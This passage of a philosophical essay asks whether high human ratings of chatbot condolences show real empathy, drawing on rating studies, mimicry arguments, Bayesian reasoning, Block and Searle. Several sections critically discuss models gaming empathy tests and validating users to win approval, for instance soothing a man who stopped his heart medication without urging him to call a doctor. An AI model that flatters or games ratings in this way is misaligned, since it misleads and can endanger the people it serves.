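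Tagesson and Stenseke then question whether empathy has to be scarce to count. In a study they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and more willing to hug a member of another social group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the people hugged would think less of the hug if they knew what had prompted it. They are probably right, but empathy can be unlimited and still require something of the giver. The hugger had to stop, approach a stranger and risk being turned down. A model that answers millions of people at once does nothing comparable for any of them.

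Finally, they imagine an AI that belongs to one person, cares about that person more than anyone else and shows more empathy as the relationship deepens. This would answer the complaint that a chatbot treats everyone alike. But a company could sell a million such companions, each devoted to its owner from the first day, and being put first by something made to do so doesn't make a person very special. The companion might still be dependable, and if people want a signal of dependability, Perry's newer account gives them less reason to look down on it. A companion that answers every night is easier to predict than most friends, though it can't promise practical help such as a lift to the hospital.

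Tagesson and Stenseke's first objection is the most important, and it applies to more than Perry's argument. If a recipient can be wrong to deny that someone empathises with her, she can also be wrong to believe it. This is a problem for anyone who infers that a machine is empathic because people rate its words highly.

### Whose verdict should count?

Anyone who uses human judgement to argue that machines are empathic has to choose between judges who know the source and judges who don't. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the highest ratings came from people who wrongly believed a human was writing. They are the worst judges to rely on, because many of them would presumably lower their ratings if they learned the truth.

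Whether judges should know who wrote a reply depends on what they are judging. Hiding the source stops readers from marking down a good reply because they dislike machines, much as a screen at an orchestra audition stops the jury from being swayed by a musician's sex or looks. The screen is fair because the orchestra is choosing a sound. Blind judging suits expressed empathy for a similar reason, since expressed empathy is in the words. But if the question is whether the writer cared, the source may be relevant, and hiding it would then remove evidence along with the prejudice.

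Blind judges may not be neutral either, because they may assume that a human wrote what they are reading. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, readers rated the quality of GPT-4's advice at 4.08 when it had no label, 4.13 when it was labelled as human and 3.91 when it was labelled as AI. The unlabelled score was closer to the human-labelled one, which suggests that readers assume a human author by default, but the differences are too small to be sure. If people come to suspect AI everywhere, ratings of unlabelled replies could fall even if the words stay the same.

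Judges who knew the source had more information than blind judges, and they often still rated the model's words as more empathic. They differed from blind judges mainly in giving the model a smaller lead. Their choices favoured humans more clearly than their ratings did. Their judgments are the relevant ones for deciding whether to offer people a chatbot, unless the provider intends to deceive its users.

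Yet the label "AI" gives a reader no information about how the model works, so she relies on what she already believed about machines. A description of the model's motives can change her judgment even if it is false, as the experiment with the supposedly caring AI shows. Long experience with an AI may also mislead people. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue that users of AI companions correctly notice that a companion adapts to them but can misunderstand how. Users may wrongly infer that the companion has come to care about them, when the changes are typically stored as text that anyone with access can edit and the underlying network stays the same.

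The effect of believing that a machine wrote the words is a problem for the definitional claim, which says that to be empathic is just to be judged empathic under suitable conditions. If the judge doesn't know who wrote the text, a swindler's letter that reads as well as a friend's is just as empathic. If she knows only whether the text is labelled as human or machine, a model could become more empathic just because advertising improved people's opinion of it. A defender of the claim needs a judge who knows the relevant facts about the writer, and has to say which facts are relevant without assuming what empathy is.

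The difference between blind and informed verdicts is less of a problem for the evidential claim, because the two can be evidence about different things. Blind ratings are good evidence of what is in the words. The best judge of what lies behind the words would know how the model produced its reply and what was going on inside it at the time. Her opinion would deserve more weight than a thousand ratings, but only because of what she knew, and other people could examine the same facts for themselves.

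## Do high ratings show that the writer empathised?

The evidential claim, that being judged empathic is good evidence of empathy, should hold for people before anyone applies it to machines. If it does, people who empathise more should write replies that readers find more empathic. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, looked for this connection in 968 American adults and found almost none.

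Participants first rated how well eight statements about empathy described them. Each then had three typed conversations of about four minutes with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble. One character's father had just died, and another character had just lost her job. GPT-4o also scored what the participants wrote. They gained points for encouraging the character to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and lost points for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation to themselves.

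Self-rated empathy explained between 0% and 0.4% of the variation in these scores (R² from 0.000 to 0.004). Even the higher figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. Suppose you picked two participants at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating also had the higher score. If both measures follow a normal distribution, your chance of winning would be

1/2 + arcsin(0.06) / π ≈ 52%.

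Participants' reports on each conversation predicted their scores no better. How strongly they agreed that they had empathised with the character explained 0.1% of the variation in their scores. They thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87% of the conversations, but GPT-4o judged that they had done so effectively in only 9%.

Coaching made far more difference. Some participants received about 120 words of written feedback from GPT-4o between conversations, and their scores rose by about one standard deviation. Two videos lasting 92 seconds in total raised scores by about half as much. GPT-4o's instructions were to suggest specific things to say rather than ask people to "show empathy". Such advice taught people what to write, but it is unlikely to have made them feel much more for the next character.

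One of the most improved participants first talked with a woman whose mother had just received a cancer diagnosis. The participant's own mother had received one the year before. The participant advised the woman to take leave from work and wrote, "i went back home 1500 miles for a month". Two conversations later, after coaching, the same participant told a bereaved son "i feel your sadness" and asked for his fondest memory of his father. The later messages fit the scoring rules much better. But if the participant shared the other person's feelings in either conversation, it may well have been in the first.

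### How far to trust this result

GPT-4o played the sufferers, coached the participants and marked their work, so it could have given higher marks to people who sounded like it. Kumar and colleagues had reason to trust its marks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had compared experts, crowdworkers and three models as judges of 200 real conversations. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), the models judged almost as well as the experts and much better than the crowdworkers.

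Kumar and colleagues also asked 150 people which of two conversations would make someone with a problem feel more heard. People picked the conversation that GPT-4o had scored higher 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% when they differed by five, and 93% when they differed by ten. So the scores reflect human readers' judgements, at least when the difference is large.

The measure of the participants' own empathy is a bigger weakness. Seven of the eight statements are about catching other people's feelings, such as feeling pain in your leg when a film character injures theirs, or becoming anxious when someone fidgets. The eighth is "I am an empathetic person". None is specifically about caring for other people's welfare or being able to work out what they think. People may also misjudge themselves or want to look good. Although 91% of participants found the troubles realistic,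 nobody was suffering, so the study can't show how feeling for a real friend affects what people write.

Given these limits, we can't conclude that feeling makes no difference to the words. But a stranger can tell almost nothing from a skilful reply about how readily its writer reports sharing others' feelings.

### Mimicry

The way language models are trained raises a further problem. A model learns from text in which people comfort each other, and its developers then adjust it until judges like its answers. Both kinds of training would produce empathic-sounding replies whether or not the model also acquired anything like concern.

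The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) make a general argument of this kind in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and viceroy butterflies have similar wings, so predators avoid both. A monarch's wings are a good sign that it is toxic. But the best explanation of the viceroy's wings is how predators react to the resemblance, so the wings alone are no reason to think that the viceroy is toxic.

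In general, a mimic has a visible feature because the feature resembles one that something else has, and because an audience takes that feature as a sign of something further. The audience need not be fooled. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic in this sense, even if the child who owns it knows that it doesn't intend to greet anyone.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a language model is a mimic because its initial training rewards it only for matching human text. If people had written different things about the same world, the model would write different things too. So we can't infer consciousness from features of its text that would indicate consciousness in a person. This doesn't show that the model lacks consciousness, but anyone who says it is conscious needs another argument.

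The same reasoning applies to much of empathy. When a friend writes, "I'm so sorry you never got to tell him", the sentence normally indicates sorrow or concern, but there is a good explanation for a model writing it that involves neither: people write such sentences to the bereaved, and judges approve of them. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a model becomes less of a pure mimic when developers reward it for correct answers or for achieving goals. But a message of consolation, unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, can often be checked only by how judges react to it.

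People also learn to console by imitation. In about a quarter of the conversations that followed coaching from GPT-4o, participants reused at least one three-word phrase from its examples, such as "it sounds like". Schwitzgebel and Pober answer a similar point about how children learn to talk. A child learns the word "no" from other people, but says it because she doesn't want her dinner. A man who is sorry about a death may copy a sentence from a card because he can't find his own words, while a salesman may copy the same sentence to keep a customer. Only the salesman is a mimic in the relevant sense, but a reader couldn't tell which man was the mimic from the sentence alone.

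The argument has less force against cognitive empathy. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that successful mimicry sometimes requires having the feature being mimicked. For example, the obvious way to behave for years as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. Similarly, a model that answers a long and unusual message well has to keep track of who did what, what the writer wanted and what she regrets. It probably couldn't do this for thousands of different messages without working out something about people's states of mind. The argument has more force against concern, because swindlers regularly write convincingly as if they cared.

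### Markers that a system can learn

The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a related problem in testing for sentience. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he says that we can reasonably infer feelings from behaviour in animals whose nervous systems and evolutionary history are similar to ours. With AI, we don't know whether feeling requires a biological nervous system. We also face what he calls the "gaming problem", because the system has learned from trillions of words and was trained to mimic human behaviour. If it shows all the markers of sentience, Birch writes in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, it may be sentient, or it may have learned how to persuade us that it is.

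A better empathy test is hard to devise because the questions on the CARE measure, textbooks on active listening and studies of what makes people feel heard are all public, and may well be in a model's training text. A chimpanzee that puts an arm round the loser of a fight can't have learned to do so from such texts. A model can game a test without setting out to deceive, simply because its training rewarded answers that met similar criteria.

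Birch's point about evidence for sentience also applies to empathy, although the two are different, since a creature could feel pain and care about nobody else. A marker is useful only if it appears more often when the thing it marks is present, and that connection is weaker if a system has learned to produce the marker whether or not the thing is there.

### How much should a high rating change our minds?

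Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can show the size of this effect. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some unfamiliar writer has empathic concern. A writer with concern would get high ratings 80% of the time, and a writer without it only 10% of the time. High ratings are then eight times likelier if concern is present, and after seeing them you should raise your estimate to

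(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

Now suppose the writer is a system that developers have trained until its replies please judges. It would probably get high ratings with or without concern, say 80% of the time with it and 70% without it. The ratings are now only about 1.14 times likelier if concern is present, and the result is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 11%.

At this ratio, high ratings should hardly change anyone's mind, whatever their starting point. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 53%. High ratings should not make a believer more sceptical, either.

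Collecting more ratings won't help much, because the same training lies behind all of them and so they are not independent. If they were independent, and each high rating were 1.14 times as likely for a model that cares as for one that doesn't, ten of them would raise the estimated probability of concern from 10% to about 30%. But once you know that a model's training makes its replies popular, the first few high ratings lead you to expect the tenth, whether or not the model cares. Agreement among a thousand readers can therefore establish how the replies read while barely changing the probability that the model cares.

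Someone who thinks high ratings are evidence of empathy can dispute the 70% figure, and for cognitive empathy the objection seems right. If a system that understood nothing about people would get high ratings only 20% of the time, those ratings would raise the estimated probability that a system understands people from 10% to about 31%. For concern, the coaching results suggest that a high figure is realistic, since a few hundred words of technique substantially improved people's scores.

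### Is it the wisdom of the crowd?

Thornton compares a model's replies to the averaged guesses at Galton's livestock fair, where individual errors cancel out. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that this is a "mundane mechanism", no more superhuman than averaging guesses about a cow. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* sets out the full argument. If this argument is right, a model can score higher than most people without having any empathy of its own.

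Whether the analogy fits depends on how a model chooses its words. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a program that copies many people can outperform all of them. Suppose that *k* people would each answer a message in their own way, and that person *i* gives answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*). A program that learns to predict them perfectly, without knowing who is writing, learns the mixture

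*f*(*y*) = (*f*₁(*y*) + *f*₂(*y*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*)) / *k*.

If a language model simply draws its answers from a mixture of different people's answers, its answers will be as good on average as theirs. It therefore can't do better on average than the best person.

A model can do better if it favours common answers, and most language models have a setting for this, called temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to one. Suppose 40% of people would begin by acknowledging the bereaved woman's regret, 30% by giving advice, 20% by describing a loss of their own and 10% by joking. The model would acknowledge her regret 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 72% at 0.25 and about 95% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature is like holding a vote among the people whose writing the model learned from, because it makes the model give the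 most common answer more often.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained one small model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. So a model can outplay everyone it learned from through something like a majority vote.

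But a vote picks the most common answer, which may not be the best one. If 40% of people had begun with advice and 30% with the woman's regret, a low temperature would have made the model give advice nearly every time. Errors cancel only when people make different ones, but many people make the same one by giving advice too soon. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the coach's sentences urged participants not to do this.

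Zhang and colleagues also deliberately left out later training on human approval. That training is probably a bigger reason than averaging why chatbots acknowledge feelings before they advise. It is more like showing readers thousands of drafts and continuing to write the kind they prefer, whereas nobody told the guessers at Galton's fair how they were doing.

Either a vote or training on approval could make models' replies uniform, so the uniformity doesn't settle which explanation is better. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter in the same five scenarios. The models' replies scored highly but resembled one another much more than people's did. On a measure where zero means that another reply has the same meaning, the models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, while randomly chosen people averaged 0.44. Part of this difference arises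 because each model answered every scenario twenty times, while the human replies came from many different people. Either explanation could also account for the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found.

### Does a dull explanation exclude empathy?

Thornton concludes that we are not getting empathy from AI, only a synthesis of human empathy. The explanation doesn't establish this. One could explain a nurse's kindness by her upbringing, her training and the activity of her nerve cells without showing that she doesn't care about her patients. An explanation rules out empathy only if it describes the mechanism fully enough to show that the mechanism involves none, as the rules of ELIZA did.

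Averaging guesses about a cow is simple arithmetic, so it plainly involves no understanding of cows. But each guesser had looked at the cow, whereas nobody whose consolations the model learned from had read the woman's message about her father. Something in the network therefore has to select the consolations that are relevant to her.

The chess models had a similar task, because after about fifteen moves most games reach positions that were not in the models' training data. The models were not given the rules or the players' ratings. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that one model's internal states reflected which side was winning. So a model that works by something like voting may still need to assess the situation before applying the vote.

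*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) considers imagined AI agents with virtual bodies, and allows that the mechanisms behind their mimicry might be functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour. Evidence for this would have to come from the mechanisms, but the possibility is enough to show that "it only mimics us" doesn't imply "it has nothing like our capacities". Thornton's account makes it more likely that a model without concern would get high ratings, which makes the ratings weaker evidence of concern but isn't evidence that concern is absent.

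### What else do the ratings reward?

People often like to hear that they are right. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy* argues that models trained on human feedback learn to give unconditional positive regard, because this satisfies users, and so struggle to offer the criticism that psychotherapy often needs. It describes this as deliberate, though it may be mostly a side effect of asking people which answers they prefer. Desmond Ong likewise told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language "in the wrong context, could actually be very harmful".

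A man might write that he has stopped taking his heart tablets because he is sick of his family nagging him. A reply that only sympathises with his frustration might well get a higher rating than one that also tells him to ring his doctor today, because unsolicited advice loses points under Kumar and colleagues' rules. Someone who cared about him would presumably give the advice even if it lowered their rating.

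Those rules suited the characters in the experiment because the researchers had written the characters to respond well to them. For example, the bereaved son's background story specified that he needed someone to acknowledge his pain and did not need to hear "Time heals all wounds". This is a sensible way to teach a skill, but it can't show how many grieving people would prefer advice, distraction or a story about someone else's loss.

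Longer responses may also get higher ratings, as some of the medical comparisons suggested, but ratings can rise without added length. Coached participants improved while writing about as much as before, averaging 202 words per conversation about personal troubles before training and 207 afterwards. Length is therefore a less likely explanation of their higher scores, but better technique doesn't show that they felt more concern.

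Ratings also depend on whose idea of empathy the judges apply. In *Is Empathic AI Possible?*, Atari, Şeker and Zewail argue that human empathy takes several forms, rather than one correct form that engineers only need to find. They also note that people belong to many overlapping groups, and that widely used models show cultural biases and moral stereotypes. They recommend asking "What kind of empathy?" and "Empathy for whom?"

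Such variation may exist even within one language. In most of the top-rated Reddit comments that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, the commenter disclosed something about their own life. Kumar and colleagues, however, count turning the conversation to oneself as a fault. The two standards can be compatible, since someone can briefly mention their own loss while keeping the focus on the other person. But a judge who had learned one standard could easily mark down replies that the other community valued. Kumar and colleagues studied only Americans and leave other cultures to future work.

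If a model's replies please American raters and offend readers elsewhere, its concern for people is the same in both cases. The ratings differ because its manners suit one group better than the other, as can happen to a kind person who moves abroad. A low rating can therefore be as misleading as a high one about whether the writer empathised.

### We judge each other by behaviour too

The best reply to all this is that we can't observe other people's feelings either. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes an argument from this point, much like Turing's appeal to a polite convention. Its example is a machine that behaves exactly like a person, even in how it responds to context and expresses emotion in live conversation. The paper argues that our everyday confidence in other people's consciousness rests on behaviour and interaction, so to be consistent we must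 either extend that confidence to the machine or suspend judgement about people as well. On this view, anyone who treats them differently must be relying on something outside the interaction, which the paper calls "metaphysical commitments".

No such machine exists yet, and people could easily tell the speech systems of 2025 from humans by their rhythm and emotional expression. But the argument would be weak even if one did exist, because facts outside the interaction can be ordinary. Suppose two students hand in identical, perfect exam papers, and you then learn that one had the answer sheet. His paper no longer shows that he knows the subject, although he may know it. You can conclude this from how he produced his answers, without any metaphysics.

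We also give people's kind words less weight when we know they were trained or required to say them. A call-centre worker who says "I completely understand how frustrating that must be" may mean it, but we know she has a script and a supervisor. Parents train children to say sorry, which is one reason a child's apology may not prove much. Giving a model's condolences less weight because of how it learned them is therefore not a special prejudice against machines.

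It also doesn't require believing that only flesh and blood can have a mind. Schwitzgebel and Pober would by default attribute consciousness to aliens that pursued goals, communicated and cooperated in ways as complex as ours, whatever their bodies were made of. If many such species exist, it would be strangely lucky for humans to be the only conscious one. The aliens' behaviour is evidence of consciousness because it didn't develop as an imitation of ours. *Behaviourism's Revenge*, from Closer To Truth, takes seriously the idea that we should base our beliefs about minds on behaviour, but it also acknowledges that language models' behaviour derives from human behaviour.

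Our confidence in other people's empathy also depends on more than what they say. Each of us knows from our own case that people can feel sorry for others, and other people have similar brains and lives. If you already think it 90% likely that a friend cares about you, a letter that is 1.14 times likelier if she does than if she doesn't raises this only to 91%. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that polished words are weak evidence of how much strangers share others' feelings, so when we trust someone's empathy, we probably rely mostly on other things, such as how they have behaved over the years. In most experiments with language models, the judges see only the words.

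Different training could make a model's behaviour better evidence of empathy. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that their argument would no longer apply to models that learned mainly by dealing with the world and achieving practical goals in it. Suppose developers rewarded a model only for how people were doing six months after a conversation, not for how much they had liked its replies. It might learn to tell the man with the heart condition something he didn't want to hear. That would be better evidence of a tendency to promote his welfare than a high rating from him on the day of the conversation, though a sceptic could still ask whether that tendency amounts to caring about him.

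## Could the right behaviour be all that empathy is?

Behaviourists hold that a being that says and does everything an empathic person would say and do is empathic, and that nothing more is required. This is the most ambitious form of the definitional claim. It conflicts with the position of a sceptic who grants that a model reliably promotes people's welfare but still asks whether it cares about them, because that question assumes that caring is something more. The philosophers who have defended something like behaviourism wrote mostly about thinking, belief, consciousness or moral status, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to empathy.

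### Four cases for judging by behaviour

Turing compared his game to an oral examination in which an examiner asks a machine about a sonnet it has written. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if the answers stayed this "satisfactory and sustained", even Professor Jefferson would not call the machine "an easy contrivance", as he might if it only played a recording of somebody reading a sonnet. So Turing gave weight to how a machine handles follow-up questions, whereas most experiments on consoling replies examine the reply without asking any. He argued that we accept such answers from other people as evidence of thought, not that thinking consists in giving them.

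Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives an account of what a mental state is. You can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assuming that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. If you can reliably make many predictions about something this way, he counts it as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". For example, if you overheard a woman on the telephone asking someone to pick up some wine when he brings the boss to dinner, you could predict that a car would soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics would need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing.

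The stance has to tell you something new. Dennett admits that you could treat a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. You would correctly predict that it won't move, but you knew that already.

For empathy, the test is whether supposing that someone cares about you lets you predict things you couldn't predict otherwise. If the woman whose father died supposes that her friend wants her to be all right, she can predict that he will ring on the anniversary of the death and tell her fewer stories about his own father. If she supposes the same of a chatbot, she can predict that its next reply will be kind, but she could predict that equally well by supposing that it writes what people like to read. Until the chatbot does something she could predict only by supposing that it wants her to be all right, that supposition adds nothing to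 her predictions.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that we agree has moral status, we should grant the robot the same status. He calls this ethical behaviourism. Suppose you learned that your spouse of twenty years came from the Andromeda galaxy and had a silicon-based body. Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating them as someone who matters, given how they still behave. He allows that moral status may ultimately depend on something inner, such as the ability to feel pain. But he argues that we can only infer such things from behaviour, so behaviour has to be enough to justify our belief in them. Despite its name, then, ethical behaviourism is closer to the evidential claim than to the definitional one.

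Applying it to empathy rather than moral status changes the consequences of a mistake, because we would be relying on the robot instead of deciding what we owe it. If we wrongly conclude that a robot feels pain, we treat it more gently than we need to. If the bereaved woman wrongly concludes that a machine cares about her, she may lean on it instead of her friend and find in March that it can't visit her. It is therefore safer to give a robot the benefit of the doubt about pain than about empathy. The relevant behaviour also takes longer to observe. An animal can cry out and recoil in a moment, but we judge whether people care about us by how they act over months.

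*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the theory is strongest as an inference to the best explanation, on which we should credit a robot with pain if pain best explains what it does. The mimicry argument then becomes a serious problem, because training on human text and human approval offers another explanation of a model's kind words. Danaher considers a similar objection, that we have no reason to read anything into a robot's behaviour when we know somebody programmed it, and replies that evolution and upbringing designed us too. That is true, but evolution explains a mother's kindness to her baby by explaining why she cares about it, while training on approval could explain a model's kindness even if the model doesn't care about anyone.

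The philosopher Henry Shevlin approaches behaviourism through public opinion in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, a 2025 Berggruen Prize entry on the Closer To Truth website. Companion apps remember what users tell them, adapt to them and show more affection over time, and he expects growing numbers of users to sincerely conclude that the apps are conscious. Experts, who can't agree on what consciousness is, will be badly placed to correct them. Shevlin then considers a bolder idea, "metaphysical behaviourism", which holds that consciousness is partly a matter of how we interpret a being and live with it, rather than a hidden fact.

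Shevlin doesn't fully endorse this. Whether a lobster suffers in boiling water hardly seems to be up to us. He suggests a milder version, in which both public attitudes and findings about a machine's workings matter. Anyone who adopts that version for empathy has given up the pure definitional claim, because a discovery about how the machine works could change whether it counts as empathic.

### The actor and the awkward friend

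Suppose two people console the bereaved woman. One is an actor who finds the right words and whose voice catches at the right moment, but he feels nothing and does not care what becomes of her. The other is a friend who hurts for her and lies awake thinking about her father. He writes, "Sorry about your dad. Let me know if you need anything", and a panel of readers gives him two out of seven.

Nearly everyone would say that the friend shares her grief and cares about her, and that the actor does neither. But if empathy were simply consoling behaviour, the actor would have it and the friend would lack it. So the right behaviour seems neither sufficient nor necessary for empathy.

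Philosophers have used similar cases against behaviourism about pain. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, recounts Hilary Putnam's story of "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and adds the opposite case of people who pretend perfectly to be in pain. He also recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A man who wants an ice cream will take the one you hold out only if he recognises it as ice cream and doesn't mind owing you a favour. What he does depends on several mental states, so we can't define any one of them by the behaviour it produces. Similarly, a letter of condolence might come from concern, but it might also come from indifference combined with a wish to inherit money.

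Block noticed that it is easy to imagine someone perfectly pretending to be in pain, but hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. Cognitive empathy is like intelligence in this respect. If the actor can answer whatever the woman says, and always picks out what she regrets, he must have worked out what she regrets, so he has cognitive empathy however cold he is. Affective empathy and empathic concern are more like pain, and his case counts only against the idea that behaviour is sufficient for them. The definitional claim is therefore much more plausible about understanding people than about caring for them.

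A behaviourist might try to account for the friend by appealing to capacities. Block makes this argument about intelligence on the behaviourist's behalf, pointing out that a paralysed woman can't answer questions and a clever man may choose to play the fool, but both have the capacity to answer sensibly. Applied to empathy, the argument makes the behaviourist's problem worse. Most of us have the capacity to sit with a sick neighbour, but the people who care are the ones inclined to do it. The actor also has a far greater capacity to say consoling words than the friend does.

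### Block's look-up table

Block still had to deal with intelligence, which seemed impossible to fake, so he described a machine that fakes it. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only so many different sentences in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

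His argument then runs as follows:

1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything a judge might type.
2. It does so only by looking up lines that other people thought of, and so has "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. Therefore, the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

If Aunt Bertha is kind, the machine will comfort the bereaved woman as well as any aunt could. It will mention the conversation she never had with her father, because a programmer once imagined a caller with that regret and may have felt for her. Similarly, a dying mother might write letters for her daughter to open on future birthdays. The solicitor who posts them each year needn't feel the love the mother expressed in them.

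An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge types 1,000 words in the hour, and at each word has only two sensible ways to go on. The programmers would then have to prepare for

2^1000 ≈ 10^301

different sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Block is attacking a definition, and a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer about possible machines as well as actual ones.

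The calculation limits what Block's argument implies about language models. Even a network with a trillion adjustable numbers could not store a table of that size, so it must produce its replies in some other way. Block accepts that a machine's intelligence would be its own if its programmers had given it general ways of learning and solving problems. When the table produces a clever pun, though, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. His argument is therefore a reason to ask how a language model produces its condolences, but we can't learn the answer from it.

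Another objection is that Block has invented a new meaning for "intelligent". He answers with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. We would think him a genius until we learned his method, and then we would change our minds without changing what we mean by "genius". Similarly, a man with two grieving friends could send each of them whatever the other had just written to him. They might both feel deeply understood, but they would stop thinking so once they compared messages.

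Block rules out only one way of producing sensible answers, and he doesn't require minds to work like ours. He says that if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because they processed information differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A behaviourist who argues this has to identify which behaviour shows it, and that will be difficult because Block stipulates that the machine gives a sensible answer to everything the judge could type.

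### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980, has a wider target. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in messages written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the book tells him to. To the people outside, his answers read like a native speaker's.

Searle argues from the premises that a computer program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form, that the man follows such rules as well as any computer could, and that he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. If his argument is right, it applies to every language model, however it works, while Block's applies only to machines like Block's table.

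If the bereaved woman wrote to the room in Chinese, the man inside might hand out a reply that made her weep with relief. But he doesn't understand Chinese, so he wouldn't know that he had consoled her or that anyone had died, and he couldn't be sorry for her.

Searle's critics usually answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, with its rules and records, may understand Chinese although he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics can say that the memorised program would amount to a second mind, whose thoughts the man can't access. That sounds bizarre, but so does a man memorising such a book, and it is unclear how far to trust our reactions to him. Shevlin points out that Searle's and Block's thought experiments about machines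 both appeal to intuition, and that people who grow up with AI tutors and companions may have different intuitions.

Others suggest connecting the symbols to the world by giving the room cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols. The suggestion may be more convincing for empathy than for language in general, because someone who could see the woman's face and bring her a meal would at least be dealing with her and not just with her sentences.

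Shevlin's essay also quotes Searle's remark that nobody expects a computer model of London's rainstorms to leave us wet. The comparison doesn't settle much, because a computer model of addition really does add. Working out what the woman regrets seems similar to addition, since a system that reliably gets the answer has worked it out. Sharing her grief seems more like the rain, where a simulation doesn't produce the real thing. Concern is harder to place, because it includes a motive as well as any feeling.

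### Everything the agent would do

A behaviourist can reasonably object that the story of the actor describes only one evening, and that what matters is everything he would do over years, including when nobody is watching and when it requires some sacrifice. Danaher gives the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining about a sore leg. If you see him running and jumping in the street the next day, you conclude from his behaviour alone that he was pretending.

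By Thursday the actor has forgotten the woman's name. He doesn't pick up when she rings at three in the morning, and he wouldn't turn down a day's filming to drive her to the funeral. The friend drives her there, stays to wash up and rings again in March. We can correctly tell the two apart by their full behaviour, and the clumsy message is only a small part of the friend's.

Suppose instead that the actor never stops. For thirty years he visits her, lends her money he can't spare and passes up good parts to be near her, with no audience and no prospect of an inheritance. It is then hard to say in what sense he doesn't care about her welfare. If he were only keeping a promise to his own mother, he would behave differently once his mother released him from it, and a behaviourist can take that difference into account too. He might still feel nothing when the woman he visits cries. The behaviourist's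 answer therefore works well for empathic concern and less well for affective empathy.

It doesn't answer Block, who extends his example from conversation to everything a body can do. A robot could carry a table listing a suitable movement for every possible sequence of sights and sounds. It would visit the woman, wash up and ring her in March. A behaviourist has to say that the robot cares about her, or concede that what happens inside it matters.

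This answer also makes it harder to rely on ratings of written replies. If empathy is everything an agent would do over time, including when helping requires sacrifice, a single message is a tiny and unusually poor sample of it. People who care and people who don't behave most alike when all they have to do is write something nice, and an actor can do that better than a friend. Behaviourists should therefore be among those least impressed when readers prefer a model's condolences to a person's.

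It isn't obvious what a language model could sacrifice to help someone, since it has no free time or sleep to lose. The closest equivalent may be acting for a user's welfare when that conflicts with what its training rewarded. Suppose a company has trained a companion app to keep people talking, and a lonely user mentions that her sister has invited her over on Sunday. If the model consistently encouraged such users to go, even though that shortened the conversation, its behaviour would be better evidence of concern than sympathetic messages. Researchers would also have to check that nobody had trained it to give that advice.

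### If everyone calls it empathy

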